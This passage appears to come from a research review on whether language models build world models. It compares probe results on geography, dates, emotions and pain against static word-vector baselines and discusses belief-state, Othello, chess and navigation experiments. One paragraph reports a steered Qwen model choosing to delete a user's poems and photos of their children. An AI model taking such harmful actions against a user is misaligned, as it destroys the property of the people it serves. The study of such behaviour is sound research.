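*There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) shows a similar map. A reader commented that much simpler models would probably produce one too, just from associations between the names of nearby places.

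### Static vectors and a list of countries

Barenholtz tested that suspicion on the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had released, replacing the language model's activations with static word vectors and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. For names of several words, Barenholtz averaged the vectors. Three standard sets of vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death. Llama-2-7B reached about 0.88 and 0.78 when Barenholtz probed it the same way.

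Averaged word vectors don't distinguish one Springfield from another, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. Each is trained to predict the words around links to its article and the other articles connected to it. These vectors are still static, but each represents a single identified place or person. The table gives results for places that have such a vector, with latitude first and longitude second.

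| | R² | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Static vector for the identified place | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

So most of what the probe finds in Llama-2 can also be recovered from fixed associations, once the name has been matched to a specific place. The static vectors for identified people did about as well as Llama-2 at predicting year of death.

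Barenholtz then tested a predictor that used only each place's country and always gave the average position of that country's places. It scored 0.96 on latitude and 0.97 on longitude, higher than Llama-2. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the model's average prediction for the correct country, the R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93. Information about where towns lie within a country therefore raised Llama-2's score less than errors about which country they were in lowered it.

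R² on a world scale is a poor test for a map. Countries are small compared with the planet, so a list of countries scores 0.96, close to a perfect map's 1. The correlation within countries is a better test, because a list of countries would score 0. For Llama-2, this correlation is 0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude, so there is only a little order within countries.

Dates are less informative because the deaths are spread over nearly 2,800 years, so a predictor given only the century of each death scores almost exactly 1. Any accurate timeline would also get most of its score from placing people in the right century. Llama-2's median error was 95 years, so its poor ordering of people within a century (a correlation of 0.12) may reflect imprecision more than a tendency to group people by century.

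### Taking the country out of the activations

Barenholtz also removed from the activations everything a linear model could predict from the country alone, then trained new probes on what was left. R² fell to 0.01 or less in both Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, although this step removed only a fifth to a quarter of the variation in the activations.

The collapse would occur even in a network with a perfect map. The removal leaves every country with roughly the same average activations, so no linear probe can tell that one country lies north of another. Since 96% of the variation in latitude is between countries, the score could then reach only about 0.04. Within countries, the new probes' predictions for Llama-2 still had a correlation of 0.55 with true latitude and 0.53 with true longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe on the same places. The original probe was fitted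 to the whole world, so information about positions within a country would have improved its fit very little.

Word associations account for only part of this finer order. When Barenholtz also removed what static vectors could predict beyond the country, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore contains more than a list of countries. The rest could be a map or a list of smaller units such as states, since a page about a town in Texas will usually mention Texas.

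Barenholtz also left out whole continents. Every system predicted the missing continent's coordinates less accurately than guessing their average would have. Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the Americas were missing, its typical error in longitude was 153 degrees, which is most of the way to the opposite side of the world. Llama-2 did somewhat better on missing periods of history, with an R² of 0.19, while the static vectors had negative scores.

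A missing continent is a much harder test than a missing country, which usually has neighbours in the training data. Without the Americas, the probe has to extrapolate far beyond the longitudes it was trained on. The failure shows that Llama-2 does not have a single straight scale for longitude that a probe could learn in Europe and Asia and apply to Brazil. A network would fail in the same way if it had accurate local maps that didn't share one scale, or if it represented the Earth as round, since longitude is not a straight line. In *Muddles about models*, Marcus reports Davis's related objection that the probe's longitude runs from −180 to 180 degrees without the two ends joining.

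### Why it looks like institutional grouping

The words associated with each region are often products of institutions. Barenholtz looked for words whose vector similarity to place names changed from west to east. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western places were closer to the names of American universities, such as "purdue" and "baylor". Neither group of words describes a location. Spelling follows the conventions of schools and publishers, and it correlates with longitude because Britain and the countries that adopted its spelling mostly lie east of America.

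Removing the subspace spanned by country names from the GloVe vectors reduced the latitude probe's performance about three times as much as removing a subspace spanned by similar random words. Removing the subspace spanned by climate words also reduced performance more than the random words did, but much less than country names did. Most of the latitude signal remained after either removal, which means that many kinds of words carry it.

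Places in one country share a government, a currency and usually a language, and people write about them together. They also lie close to one another, so a network that groups places by country can appear to group them by location. Border towns would help distinguish the two. Strasbourg is just across the Rhine from the German town of Kehl and about 400 km from Paris. A network that organized places by distance would put Strasbourg next to Kehl, while one that organized them by country would put it with Paris. Barenholtz recommends tests of this sort, using places whose location differs from what their names and neighbours would suggest.

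The table above also contains the best evidence against a purely institutional reading. Half of Llama-2's predictions fall within 758 km of the true location, compared with 2,448 km for the static vectors of identified places. Pythia-2.8B has almost the same R² as those vectors but only half their median error. R² depends heavily on the worst mistakes, so it can hide a large difference in typical accuracy. Llama-2 and the static vectors also each have an advantage in this comparison. The static vectors are given each place's identity and come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the dataset. Llama-2 has to work out the identity from the name, but it learned from about two trillion words and word pieces. Its smaller error could come from richer associations, such as which river or motorway a town is on, or from something closer to a map. Barenholtz does not claim to rule out a map.

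### Newer models

Barenholtz tested no transformer larger than Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, and says the baseline should be run against larger ones. Studies of newer models lack that baseline, but some test locations within a single country, where knowing the country doesn't help. Decoupes and Guille (2026), in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, asked Llama, Mistral and Qwen models for the coordinates of the 1,000 largest towns in metropolitan France. The best, Mistral-Small-24B, had an average error of 87 km, far less than if it had placed every town in the middle of France.

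However, a model could give such answers by recalling coordinates it had read, since reference works print them. Some of the mistakes look like faulty recall. Several Mistral and Llama models left out the minus sign that marks longitudes west of Greenwich, which put towns in Brittany equally far to the east. Someone reading positions off a map would be unlikely to make that mistake. Decoupes and Guille also trained linear probes on 100 of the towns and tested them on the other 900. The probes became more accurate as the models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, but without static vectors for comparison, it is hard to know how much of that accuracy comes from association.

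Recent models still match coordinates to countries much more accurately than to cities. *GPSBench* (2026) tested 14 models on this task. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best, with 97% accuracy for countries, 73% for provinces and 23% for cities, and GPT-5.1 scored 81%, 61% and 13%. Cities are smaller than countries, so an imprecise internal map would produce this pattern. Adding random noise to the coordinates changed the scores relatively little, which suggests that the models were not just matching memorized digits.

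*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models have very little geographic knowledge at the scale of a single city. GPT-OSS's and Qwen3.5's descriptions of locations in Los Angeles and London scored lower than descriptions drawn at random from the training set, and Gemma 4 did only slightly better. However, the scoring measured similarity of wording, which favored the random descriptions because they were already in the right style.

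The result that is hardest to explain by the associations of place names comes from an informal experiment. In *How does a blind model see the earth*, a writer called henry asked models whether each point on a grid of latitudes and longitudes was land or water. Most of these points have no name. Willison (2025) reproduced the map from Gemini 2.5 Flash as one of the better results. Because coastlines are physical features rather than institutions, this suggests real geographic knowledge, but the experiment tested only the models' answers and not how their activations are organized.

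### Emotion and pain

Researchers have made similar claims about emotions, which, unlike places, can't be checked against an atlas. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions, without using the emotion's name or any direct synonym. They found directions in the model's activations that corresponded to the emotions. They intended the ban on synonyms to show that the directions represent more than words.

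Those stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that a smaller model had written from the same instructions, covering 12 emotions. Classification with averaged static vectors was correct 41% to 51% of the time on new topics, compared with 8% for random guessing. Using only the vector for the emotion's name, without any stories, gave 28% to 33%. The instructions banned the emotion's name and its synonyms, but a story about despair will still mention arrests, lost jobs and departing wives, and those words appear near "desperate" in other text.

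In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a pain direction in 25 open language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 100 sentences describing physical, social and other kinds of pain, and 100 describing things like fear, bad news and harmless bodily sensations. To get the direction, they subtracted the average activation for the non-painful sentences from the average for the painful ones and removed the strongest patterns in the non-painful ones. This direction separated new painful sentences from non-painful ones with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00. Barenholtz got 0.85 to 0.88 with static vectors. The language models' directions could tell pain from intense pleasure, but the static direction was much weaker at this (0.66 to 0.71).

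The latest version of *The Pain Axis*, from October 2026, accepts that static vectors can separate the sentences but argues that they lack the direction's other properties. In one test, the models read some conversations in which a user insulted or threatened them and others in which the user was suffering. The pain direction's response was 1.03 higher on a standardized scale when the harm was aimed at the model. For four sets of static vectors, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. The direction's response also depended on who the words were about, falling in nearly every model when the user said "I'm an idiot" instead of "You're an idiot".

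That change barely affects an averaged word vector, so the language models must be computing something from the context. Tagliabue and colleagues read the activations at the point where the model is about to reply, and they acknowledge that the direction might represent the pain of whoever speaks next rather than a state of the model's own. A network trained to predict dialogue would need to learn that insulted speakers tend to sound hurt. That would still be information about usage, though richer than any fixed vector contains.

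Static vectors can't be steered, so Barenholtz leaves the behavioural findings aside. Tagliabue and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B to stop denying that it has feelings, then added the pain direction to its activations. They offered it one button that would delete a user's poems and photos of their children, and another that did nothing. It chose deletion 75% of the time, compared with 13% when they added random directions of the same size and never when they added nothing. The prompts were identical, so word associations in the input can't account for the difference.

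But the steered model did not act as if it were trying to escape pain. It was less likely than the unsteered model to press a button that promised relief with no drawback. On 52% of prompts, it named the harmful button both when asked which was better to press and when asked which was worse. Without steering, the model never chose the harmful button in 560 trials that followed abusive conversations, even though such conversations activate the pain direction.

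## When predicting a sequence requires tracking its hidden state

Suppose a machine prints 0, then 1, then the result of a coin toss, and keeps repeating this cycle. The machine's position in the cycle is the hidden state of the sequence. Someone who knew the position could predict the next symbol correctly five-sixths of the time, compared with two-thirds for someone who knew only how often each symbol follows another.

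An observer who starts reading in the middle has to infer the position. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use this machine to explain the belief state, a list of probabilities with one entry for each hidden state. Each new symbol x changes the belief state η to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability that the machine prints x and moves from one given hidden state to another. The 1 is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

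At first, the observer assigns each position in the cycle a probability of one-third. If the observer reads 0 then 1, the machine must be about to toss the coin. If the observer reads 1 then 0, the machine is equally likely to be about to print the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, but has a three-in-four chance of being 1 in the second.

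A sufficient statistic is a summary of the past that predicts as well as the whole past. The belief state is sufficient for predicting the entire future, whereas the next-symbol probabilities are sufficient only for predicting the next symbol. Language models learn by predicting the next token, so in principle they could discard the difference between 01 and 10 at that point.

### A walk with a fixed end

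*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines a world simple enough to calculate exactly. A walker starts at the centre of a grid and takes 20 steps, each to the left, right, up or down. It must end back at the centre, and every route that does is equally likely. A network receives the first few moves and has to predict the next one.

Only the walker's position (x, y) and the number of steps taken, t, affect what happens next. With τ = 20 − t steps left, the probability of each move is

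Pr(move) = ¼ × (1 − a(x + y)/τ) × (1 − b(x − y)/τ)

where a and b are both +1 for a move to the right and both −1 for a move to the left. For a move up, a is +1 and b is −1, and for a move down the signs are reversed. After six steps, a walker four squares to the right of the centre goes left with a probability of 41%, right with 13%, and up or down with 23% each. Thirty-six different sequences of moves lead to that square in six steps, and all of them have the same future. Time matters as well, because with only four steps left the walker would have to go left every time.

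In a second variant, the walk ends four squares to the left or four squares to the right of the centre, and the network isn't given the endpoint, so it has to estimate the probability of each. After six steps, a walker two squares to the right of the centre has nine times as many ways to finish on the right as on the left, so the right-hand endpoint has a probability of 90%. Position and time are enough to calculate this probability, so they remain a sufficient statistic.

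The researchers trained transformers with one or two layers on these walks. The first attention layer averages all the moves so far with nearly equal weight. Opposite moves have opposite codes, so the average is the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps, (x/t, y/t). The averaging also produces a code for time, which is roughly log t. After the researchers averaged the activations over the different routes to each position, these three numbers accounted for 86–99% of the variation at that point in the network.

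The code was almost the same whatever the rules of the walk. The researchers compared networks using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same arrangement, apart from rotation and scale. Well-trained networks for different variants scored 0.95 to 0.97, about as high as networks for the same variant. Comparisons with a one-layer network trained on a harder variant with obstacles gave lower scores, but all were at least 0.72.

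The later layers convert this shared map into the probabilities for a particular variant. For the walker that returns to the centre, the logarithm of the formula above is a sum of two terms, one for each bracket, so two numbers determine all four probabilities. The variant with two endpoints needs a third number. When the researchers passed artificial grids of positions through the later layers, the grids gradually bent into the shapes that each variant's probabilities require. Similarity between variants fell sharply in these layers, from 0.82 to 0.43 for the return walk and the one-layer obstacle network.

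The obstacles test whether a network keeps information that the next step doesn't require. They are one and three squares to the left and right of the centre, so a walker at the centre, or two squares to either side of it, can move only up or down, with equal probability. These three positions give the same probabilities for the next step but different ones for later steps, because only the centre is the destination. The transformers' activations after attention still distinguished the three positions.

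Prediction did not necessarily force the transformers to do this, since a transformer can reread all the earlier moves at every step and so could ignore the distinction until it mattered. The researchers' explanation is that averaging the moves discards their order with little computation and yields the position whether or not the next step depends on it.

A recurrent network is more constrained, because it reads one move at a time and keeps only a running summary. The researchers trained 60 recurrent networks, and nearly all predicted as well as the transformers. Linear probes could also read the position from their activations, but the three coordinates accounted for only 48–79% of the variation. So two networks can predict equally well and contain the same information about the world, yet place its states at different distances from one another. The researchers did not test either kind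 of network under a distribution shift, where this difference might affect the predictions.

### Reading and editing a game board

The best-known evidence that networks track hidden states comes from board games. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer GPT model on 20 million random legal games of Othello. The model received each game only as a list of squares, such as E3 and D6. In Othello, a player must place a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on the current colours of discs that may have flipped several times. The model's first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

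Li and colleagues trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares. A small nonlinear network misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% when they applied it to an untrained model. That left some doubt about how much of the board state the model had computed, since a more complex probe can compute more of it itself.

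Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed that doubt. They tested whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white, and a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. The earlier linear probes had failed because the model's encoding of black and white switches with every turn.

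Both groups then edited the model's internal representation of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, without changing the list of moves. They counted as errors any moves the model predicted that were illegal on the edited board and any legal moves it missed. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. Nanda and colleagues needed only to add a vector for "mine" or "yours", which reduced the average from 2.72 to 0.10.

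The edits are stronger evidence than the probes, because they show that changing the model's representation of the board changes its choice of moves in the way the rules of Othello require. Li and colleagues also tried boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards can't have appeared in training games, so the model can't have been recalling what usually follows a familiar sequence.

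The model can also find legal moves without the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Towards the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board representation still worked in these late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, which suggests that the model uses both methods. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found very similar board features in seven kinds of language model trained on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5.

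Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, obtained similar results with chess games between people. The models had 25 and 50 million parameters and learned by predicting the next character in 16 million game records. Linear probes read the board from the larger model's activations with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for an untrained model. Karvonen then found a piece that the model was about to move and deleted it from the activations. This edit raised the share of the larger model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 41% to 92%. Most of the illegal moves before the edit were attempts to move the missing piece. The edit also blurred the model's representation of other pieces.

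The chess models also tracked the players' skill, which a diagram of the board would not show. Skill helps to predict the next move because strong and weak players choose differently in the same position. A linear probe on the larger model could tell strong players from weak ones 91% of the time, compared with 69% for an untrained model. Adding a vector for high skill raised the larger model's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 17% to 43%, in games that began with 20 random moves.

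### Belief states in trained networks

The moves of a game determine the board, so the Othello model never has to weigh several possible boards. Shai and colleagues tested whether small transformers can represent uncertainty about a hidden state. They trained one on symbols from a machine with three hidden states. An observer's belief state, meaning the probabilities they assign to the three hidden states, can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the possible belief states form a fractal. A linear map from the network's final activations reproduced this fractal. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

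Another machine printed two random bits, then a third bit showing whether the first two differed. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² of 0.95) and distances between next-bit probabilities much less closely (0.31). The full pattern was spread across several layers but absent from the last, which only has to produce the next bit. Earlier layers can supply information to later positions in the sequence, so it makes sense for them to keep distinctions that will matter there.

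A belief state can need many dimensions when a world has many parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small machines in parallel and gave each combination of their outputs its own token. A joint belief about all five machines needs 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10 in total. The four-layer transformers trained on these tokens used about 10, with a separate set of directions for each machine. Separate beliefs lose some accuracy if the machines affect one another in hidden ways, but even then the networks learned them first and added more dimensions later in training. This is an inductive bias, a tendency to adopt one kind of rule when the data allow several. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) found similarly separate beliefs about agents that influence each other.

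If large language models share this bias, they should tend to separate causes that vary independently. The bias would help them less in separating a drug's pharmacology from its legal class, because the two are correlated.

Language models can also track the hidden state of a process that first appears in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models of up to 9 billion parameters sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial processes. They designed 30 of the processes themselves, so the models are unlikely to have seen those in training. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process. Replacing one belief with another inside the model moved its predictions towards those the new belief implied, while inserting random beliefs had no such effect.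 However, every belief also implies probabilities for the next letter, so the edits might have worked through those probabilities alone.

Results for other processes are less consistent. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models of up to 8 billion parameters on 75 processes, and no single algorithm matched the models' predictions on every process. They also trained a one-layer transformer on one process with three hidden states. It simply combined evidence from the last few symbols, and its weights almost exactly matched those of the best predictor that sees only eight symbols. In the larger models, they found information in early layers that later layers did not use.

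A short window was enough for the one-layer network because old symbols carried little information about the current state of that process. In Othello, a disc placed on the third move can affect which moves are legal near the end of the game. Training a network to predict well therefore pushes it to track a hidden state mainly when the evidence is spread over a long stretch of the past and recent symbols reveal little about that state.

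### Words and the scenes around them

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked at how this kind of learning departs from co-occurrence during training. They used transcripts of conversations with children that include notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the network had to learn the connection between "book" in a note and "book" in speech.

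The researchers measured how much the network's predicted probability of the spoken word "book" rose when the scene contained a book rather than something else, such as a toy. They measured this gain for 100 common nouns. Early in training, transformers showed the largest gains for words whose scene and speech tokens had often appeared in the same stretch of text. Later, that relationship weakened while the average gain kept growing. LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, gained little from the scene and depended increasingly on co-occurrence. A 12-layer transformer trained on conversations about photographs showed the same pattern as the other transformers.

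In the transformers, particular middle-layer attention heads (the units that move information between positions) made the connection by carrying information from the object in the scene to the point where the word was due. Switching off these heads late in training raised the correct word's average surprisal (higher when the network gives the word a lower probability) from 4.77 to 5.62, compared with 4.76 when the same number of random heads were switched off.

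So the transformers first learned associations between particular pairs of words and later learned something more general, perhaps a rule such as "people name the things around them", which would also help with words whose two tokens had seldom appeared together. That rule reflects how scenes influence speech, but it is still a rule about usage. A network could use it to predict that someone near a bottle of codeine is likely to mention codeine, but could not learn from it what codeine does.

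### How far ordinary text creates the same pressure

In most of these experiments, fixed rules govern how the state changes, the training data cover most of what can happen, and the state is compact enough for a small network to store. Ordinary text only partly meets each of these conditions.

The training data doesn't have to cover every kind of game. When Li and colleagues removed every Othello game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the model still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. But a model trained on about 112,000 games between human players did so 5.17% of the time, and Karvonen reports that Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they tried to edit its internal representation of the board. Training on 16 million human chess games worked, which suggests that the problem was too few games. By the same reasoning, a language model may track the state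 of a subject covered in millions of documents but rely on looser associations for one that few people write about.

Ordinary text also lacks closed rules, since much of what determines the next word never appears in the text. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) mapped belief states in language models only for sequences of numbers, partly because natural language rarely has a hidden quantity that researchers can measure. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added such a quantity by having Gemma-2-2B generate 400,000 short documents while steering it along one of eight unrelated directions at a time. The active direction usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens, then changed to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on the documents.

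A probe on this transformer identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the best possible observer, who knew the ring and had full access to Gemma, and 12.5% for guessing. Much of the probe's accuracy came from recognizing the current style of wording, since a second transformer, trained on text in which the directions changed in random order, still reached 52% on the same documents. The first transformer's average activations for the eight directions contained a faint circle in the correct order, so it did learn something about the ring. A small network can learn such hidden dynamics almost perfectly in a game, but they had only a modest effect here, where ordinary language surrounded them.

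Levinson (2026) looked for belief states in Gemma-2-9B as it read web text, without planting any beforehand, in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*. Beliefs about three hidden states should fill a triangle, and 13 groups of the model's features formed a triangle or a similar shape. In five of the 13 groups, position within the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature did. This was true of none of the three randomly assembled groups. Only one of the five also responded well to steering, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. The group that responded seems to track whether the text is in the first, second or third person. Most of the others concern sentence structure or level of formality, which are hidden states of the writing rather than of what it describes.

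Tracking whatever determines the next word helps a language model predict it, but the next word depends on a causal mechanism in the subject matter only in some texts. In hospital notes on an opioid overdose, the patient's breathing rate after a dose of naloxone depends on how much opioid is still acting on the patient's receptors, so tracking the state of those receptors would help a model predict the notes. It would help much less with a leaflet about cough syrup, where the next word hardly ever depends on the receptors.

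## Whether models carry what they learned into new tasks

The Othello networks in the previous section track the board and use it to choose legal moves, but they might not use it to learn a new task, such as judging which player has more discs. A network that does carry over its knowledge should need only a few examples of the new task, because it can build on states it already represents. Most of the tests below use small networks trained from scratch on artificial data. The few tests of large language models used versions that newer ones have since replaced.

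### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether transformers with 89 million or 1.5 billion parameters could learn a street map from directions alone. Each training example gave two intersections in Manhattan and a list of compass directions leading from one to the other. One training set contained only shortest routes, another varied the street lengths at random to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks.

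The networks produced a valid route between a new pair of intersections 96% to 99% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. A linear probe identified the current intersection from that network's activations 91% of the time.

The researchers then drew the map that a network's routes implied. They started from the real intersections and added a false street only when a route wouldn't fit the real ones. Even for the random-walk network, the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Occasional mistakes don't explain this, because when the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

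The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The shortest-route network completed 66% of its routes when 1% of turns were detours, and 6% when 10% were. The random-walk network completed 51% of its routes when 75% of turns were detours.

The training data probably explains most of this difference. Random walks include many wrong turns, so they contain more examples of how to recover from one than shortest routes do. The random-walk network also had the most data, but quantity alone doesn't seem to be enough. The network trained on varied street lengths had 14 times as much data as the shortest-route network and handled detours no better. The results were similar for Othello. When the researchers forced unusual moves, a network trained on championship games failed immediately, while one trained on synthetic games kept playing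 almost perfectly.

### Why legal moves are a weak test

Before this study, researchers often judged a network's world model by whether its next move was legal. Vafa and colleagues show that legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model, using a version of Connect Four in which the board is 1,000 rows high and the players continue until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, though it keeps no record of the board. Two positions can allow the same moves until a column fills up in one of them, hundreds of moves later.

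A better test compares longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different intersections, it should accept some continuations after one that it rejects after the other. The random-walk network almost always told different situations apart, but it scored only 0.50 out of 1 on recognizing when two routes had reached the same intersection with the same destination. Similarly, on puzzles about how three people were seated, GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but scored 0.21 on recognizing that two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible.

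### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned these two requirements into a test of a network's inductive bias. The test gives the network too little data to determine the answer and examines how it generalizes from that data.

Let φ(x) be the true state that an input x leads to. The researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled inputs. They then record its prediction m(x) for other inputs. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and calculate two scores:

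R-IB = probability that m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − probability that m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

R-IB measures whether the network respects states, meaning it treats inputs alike when they lead to the same state, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states, meaning it treats inputs differently when they lead to different states.

For example, suppose a walker starts at position 1 in a row of five and moves right (R) or left (L). The sequences R and RLR both lead to position 2, while RR and RRLR both lead to position 3. There are four ways to label these two positions. For each labeling, the table shows what three imaginary networks might predict for R, RLR, RR and RRLR, in that order, after fine-tuning on other sequences labeled the same way.

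| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Goes by position | Goes by length | Merges the positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| R-IB | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D-IB | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first network generalizes by position, so it always gives R and RLR the same answer. Its D-IB is only 0.5 because two positions receive the same label half the time by chance. The second network has learned a rule based on sequence length, so it gives different answers to inputs that lead to the same position and the same answer to inputs that lead to different positions. The third gives the same answer to every input, so its R-IB is perfect and its D-IB is the worst possible. A network that answered at random would match the ideal network's D-IB of 0.5, but its R-IB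 would also be only 0.5.

Vafa and colleagues rescaled their scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They tested five types of network on a row of five positions like this one (with an extra move for staying put) and on Othello. After training, all five types nearly always predicted legal moves.

| | Five positions: R-IB | Five positions: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
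| Transformer before training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The transformer did worst on the row of positions. The other four types read one move at a time and keep a running summary, which may make it easier to learn a position. Training the transformer on 20 million Othello games lowered its D-IB and left its R-IB unchanged.

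The transformer had learned something it could reuse. When fine-tuned to report which player had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello games was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch. The gains were smaller on two other questions about the board. The random labels are harder to learn, because boards that differ by a single disc can have opposite labels, while the number of discs changes gradually from board to board. The Othello scores also come only from positions within the first ten moves. Even so, networks that scored better on the probe tended to do better on the questions about the board, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97.

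### Merging states that allow the same next moves

To find out what the networks relied on instead of the full state, Vafa and colleagues divided pairs of different states into those that allow the same next moves and those that don't. In the row of five positions, the walker can go either way from 2, 3 and 4, but can't go left from 1 or right from 5. The three middle positions therefore form one group. In general, the grouping q puts two inputs together if the same tokens can legally come next:

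q(x) = q(x′) exactly when NextTokens(φ(x)) = NextTokens(φ(x′))

All five types of network were worse at distinguishing states from the same group than states from different groups. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for Othello boards that allowed the same moves and 0.63 for boards that didn't. The gap was smaller on the row of positions (0.63 and 0.71). The researchers also fine-tuned networks to write out the whole Othello board. Mamba networks often got the colours of discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one.

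This is a formal counterpart of grouping by usage, because it groups two states when the same things can follow them, even if the states themselves differ. A network that merged codeine with paracetamol because both words can come before "tablets" would be making the same kind of mistake. The parallel isn't exact, since almost any word can follow any other in ordinary text, so a language model would have to merge concepts whose next words have similar probabilities. Longer passages can also distinguish these concepts, just as a longer game eventually distinguishes two Othello boards. For example, an account of an overdose would mention naloxone much more often after codeine than after paracetamol.

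These results can be consistent with the earlier experiments, in which editing an Othello network's representation of a disc changed its moves correctly. A network can use its representation of the board to choose moves even if that representation is hard to reuse in a new task. Its last layers may drop whatever isn't needed for the next move, as in the belief-state experiments. If a short round of fine-tuning mostly builds on those layers, the network will generalize by legal moves even though its earlier layers represent the whole board. Neither these experiments nor the editing experiments tested this explanation.

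### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to planetary motion, to test whether a network trained only to predict planets' positions would learn Newton's law of gravity. Kepler's 17th-century description of orbits as ellipses was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also covers things other than orbits.

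A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens), learned to predict the planets' positions at the next time step. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

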